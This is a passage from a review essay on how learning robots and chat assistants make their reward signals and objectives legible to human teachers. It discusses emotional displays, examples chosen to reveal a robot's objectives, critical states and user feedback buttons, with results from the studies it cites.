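The most obvious objection to these displays is that they suggest the robot has feelings. People who taught iCub rated the expressive version as more able to feel pleasure and joy than the mechanical one. Those who saw Furhat mix emotions with speech rated it as warmer, and as more capable of feelings (p = 0.043), than did those who only heard it speak. Lycklama à Nijeholt and Broekens stress that robots "do not feel anything in the sense that biological agents do", but users who see a distressed face are not told this.

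This could affect how people teach the robot. In the bedroom story, the owner lets go of the robot when it shows fear. That was the right decision there, but someone who wants the robot out of the bedroom because a baby is asleep would see the same frightened expression. The number behind the expression shows only that the robot predicts less reward than it expected, which is no guide to whether the owner should give in.

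Sympathy may also distort the ratings that a robot learns from. In the experiment with the coloured balls, people gave an average rating of 0.93 to the robot that showed all four emotions and 0.09 to the one that showed only joy and sadness. Angelopoulos and colleagues had predicted this difference, which they interpret as empathy, and they count the prediction as confirmed, although the p-value was 0.07. If the effect is real, it has a drawback, because a teacher who rates wrong guesses leniently gives the robot less information about which guesses were wrong.

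The case for emotional displays is that people need no training to recognise a happy or sad face. Broekens and Chetouani note that parents rely on a child's expressions to judge how its learning is going. They add that continued distress might be better expressed as frustration, and that it is unclear how strong or how long an expression should be. A user who sees fear will probably expect the robot to avoid whatever it fears, so a robot that looks afraid and carries on could be more confusing than one with a blank face.

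A plain display would avoid much of this. A bar that rises when a result beats expectations carries the same information as a smile, without implying that the robot is pleased. None of these experiments compared a robot that displays emotions with such a bar, so they can't show what the emotions add.

### Behaviours that reveal a robot's objective

Even when a teacher reads every temporal-difference (TD) error correctly, the errors show only whether things went better or worse than predicted. When a chair leg fits firmly, a robot arm produces the same positive error whether it has learned to find the hole or to go to a fixed point. To tell the two apart, the teacher needs to see what the robot has learned.

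A robot can learn what a person values from their choices between motions. Huang, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, turned this around, so that a simulated self-driving car chooses examples from which a person can learn what the car values. Its reward was a weighted sum of features such as its distance from other cars, its acceleration and its progress towards its goal. The method assumes that people start with several possible sets of weights in mind and revise their probabilities after each example:

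P(weights | examples) ∝ P(weights) × P(example 1 | weights) × P(example 2 | weights) × …

The car then searches for traffic situations in which its best behaviour would most raise the probability of the true weights. On an empty road, almost any set of weights produces the same driving, so a passenger learns little about the weights from watching.

Suppose a passenger thinks a car could be one of three types. A cautious car merges ahead of another vehicle only if the gap is over 30 metres, a moderate one needs 20 metres, and a bold one needs 10. If the car merges into a gap of 25 metres, it can't be cautious. If it then brakes and merges behind when the gap is 15 metres, it can't be bold. These two well-chosen examples are enough to identify the car as moderate.

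A perfect reasoner might need only one example, because the method found a single situation in which every other set of weights would have produced a slightly different path. But people can't see such small differences, so the researchers modeled several kinds of imperfect viewers, including one who rules out a set of weights only if its best path would look clearly different from the one on the screen.

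The researchers tested these models online with 191 people, of whom 161 passed an attention check. After watching the examples, participants saw six new traffic situations, picked the car's path from four options and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. A right answer added that rating to their score, and a wrong answer subtracted it. Participants scored higher when the examples were chosen with the best model of an imperfect viewer than with the model of a perfect one (p = 0.025), though the researchers had picked that model as the best of five after seeing the results. Scores were not significantly higher than with randomly chosen situations (p = 0.23).

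The reason seems to be that some of its examples were one-sided. People who had seen the car merge in front of others but never behind them tended to think it would always merge in front. They did worse in that type of situation than people who had seen no examples of it. Showing more examples didn't help, as the number people saw had almost no correlation with their scores (r = 0.03).

When the researchers added examples to cover both strategies in each type of situation, people did better than with random examples, though the difference was barely significant (p = 0.049). Covering both strategies in randomly chosen situations was not enough. A designer making a short video of a robot's skills should therefore include times when it holds back, such as when the chair arm stops because it can't find a hole.

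### Critical states

A robot can also show the user its critical states, the situations where its choice of action matters most. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, find them by comparing the best action with an average one:

Value of the best action − average value of all actions > threshold

Here are two invented driving situations, with a threshold of 0.3.

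| Situation | Best action | Average action | Difference | Critical? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty motorway | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.01 | No |
| The car ahead brakes hard | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 | Yes |

These values are the robot's own estimates, so its list of critical states can reveal its mistakes. In the researchers' example, a self-driving car treats a red light, a pedestrian on a crossing and an empty crossing as critical. One user may refuse to ride in it because cars don't need to stop for an empty crossing. Another may ride in it but notice that the list omits pedestrians who cross the road elsewhere, and be ready to take over if one appears.

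An experiment with the video game Pong showed that the second user's inference is difficult. The researchers told 72 people about a computer player. Some heard only that it won 95% of its games, and the rest saw sets of critical states with at most one planted error. People trusted the player much less when it made a wrong move in a critical state (p < 0.0001), but their trust did not fall significantly when a critical state was missing from the set.

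The main experiment used two driving policies, one trained for 10,000 rounds and one for 3,000. They crashed about equally often, but the less trained one failed in some simple situations that the other could handle. Each of 60 people learned about both policies from either ten critical states, ten random states or a one-minute video. They then rated how likely they would be to take control in new situations.

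People who had seen critical states were significantly more likely to take control from the worse policy than from the better one (p = 0.001). Those who had seen random states or the video showed no significant difference between the two policies. This is good evidence that selecting critical states helped, because the random states gave people the same kind of information. But the test combines seven traffic situations, so it doesn't show that people would step in exactly where the worse policy fails.

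Seeing critical states also made people less likely to take control from either policy. Huang and colleagues present this as a gain in trust, and in Pong nearly half of the people who had seen a faultless set still took over unnecessarily. But the cars crashed so often that more trust in them is not obviously good.

The researchers let each policy drive and picked out the most critical moments, so the list of critical states covers only situations the robot has encountered. The list wouldn't show which rule the chair arm has learned until somebody moved the seat.

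A teacher who sees a fault must also work out which demonstration would fix it. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) compared showing teachers a robot's behaviour with telling them about the gap in its knowledge. The robot carries a cup and names a feature its teacher may have neglected, as in their study of comparison questions, but it asks for more demonstrations instead of a choice between motions. It picks a feature that varied a lot between the first demonstrations, such as the distance to a laptop.

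Twelve people gave a real robot arm three new demonstrations for each of two tasks under three conditions.

| Before the new demonstrations | Average change in the quality of the learned reward |
|---|---|
| The robot only asked for them | −0.018 |
| The robot first performed the task as it had learned it | −0.016 |
| The robot named the feature it was unsure about | +0.021 |

Watching the robot was no better than getting no information (p = 0.966), while naming the feature was better than both (p < 0.001). The changes are small on a scale where 1 is the full range of possible rewards. Part of the advantage of naming the feature may also come from the learning method, which gave the named feature extra weight in the new demonstrations only in that condition. The researchers argue that this is fair because only those teachers had been told which feature to attend to. Even so, people who watched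 the learned behaviour apparently had to diagnose the fault themselves, and they didn't diagnose it well enough to improve their teaching.

### What chat users think a thumbs-up changes

Users of chat assistants also give rewards, by clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down under an answer. *Constraining Participation* (2024) surveyed 526 people about ChatGPT's feedback buttons. Of those who reported how often they clicked a thumb, about 29% did so most times or every time they used ChatGPT. Unlike the robots above, the assistant doesn't recalculate a value after each click, so it has no immediate change to display. The company may later use the click, along with many others, to train another version of the model.

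*"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (2023) describes two beliefs users held about how ChatGPT improves. Some participants thought their input was used as an indicator of quality, and others thought it became training data. One participant believed that users' conversations would go into ChatGPT's knowledge base. The paper concludes that users' understanding was often too simple or wrong.

*Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, a 2026 study, examined the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons for rating a chatbot's answers. Participants were given scenarios in which an answer was bad in some way. They readily chose the thumbs for unhelpful or irrelevant answers. For harmful answers and technical faults, some instead looked for a way to report the problem, especially if they assumed that the thumbs only recorded a vote. Some expected to report it to the chatbot directly and thought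 this would allow a more detailed exchange.

That last expectation is partly right. An assistant that reads "the hotel has to be quiet" can use the correction in its next reply, so the user sees an effect at once, though it may not last beyond the conversation. A thumbs-down has no visible effect, but it might influence a model the user encounters months later. A user who clicks it and then gets another noisy hotel could reasonably conclude that the assistant ignores feedback or learns slowly. A short message after the click could prevent this, such as "Sent to the developers. To change this answer, tell me what was wrong." There is little direct evidence about what people think a single click changes, and a test of such a message would be easy to run.
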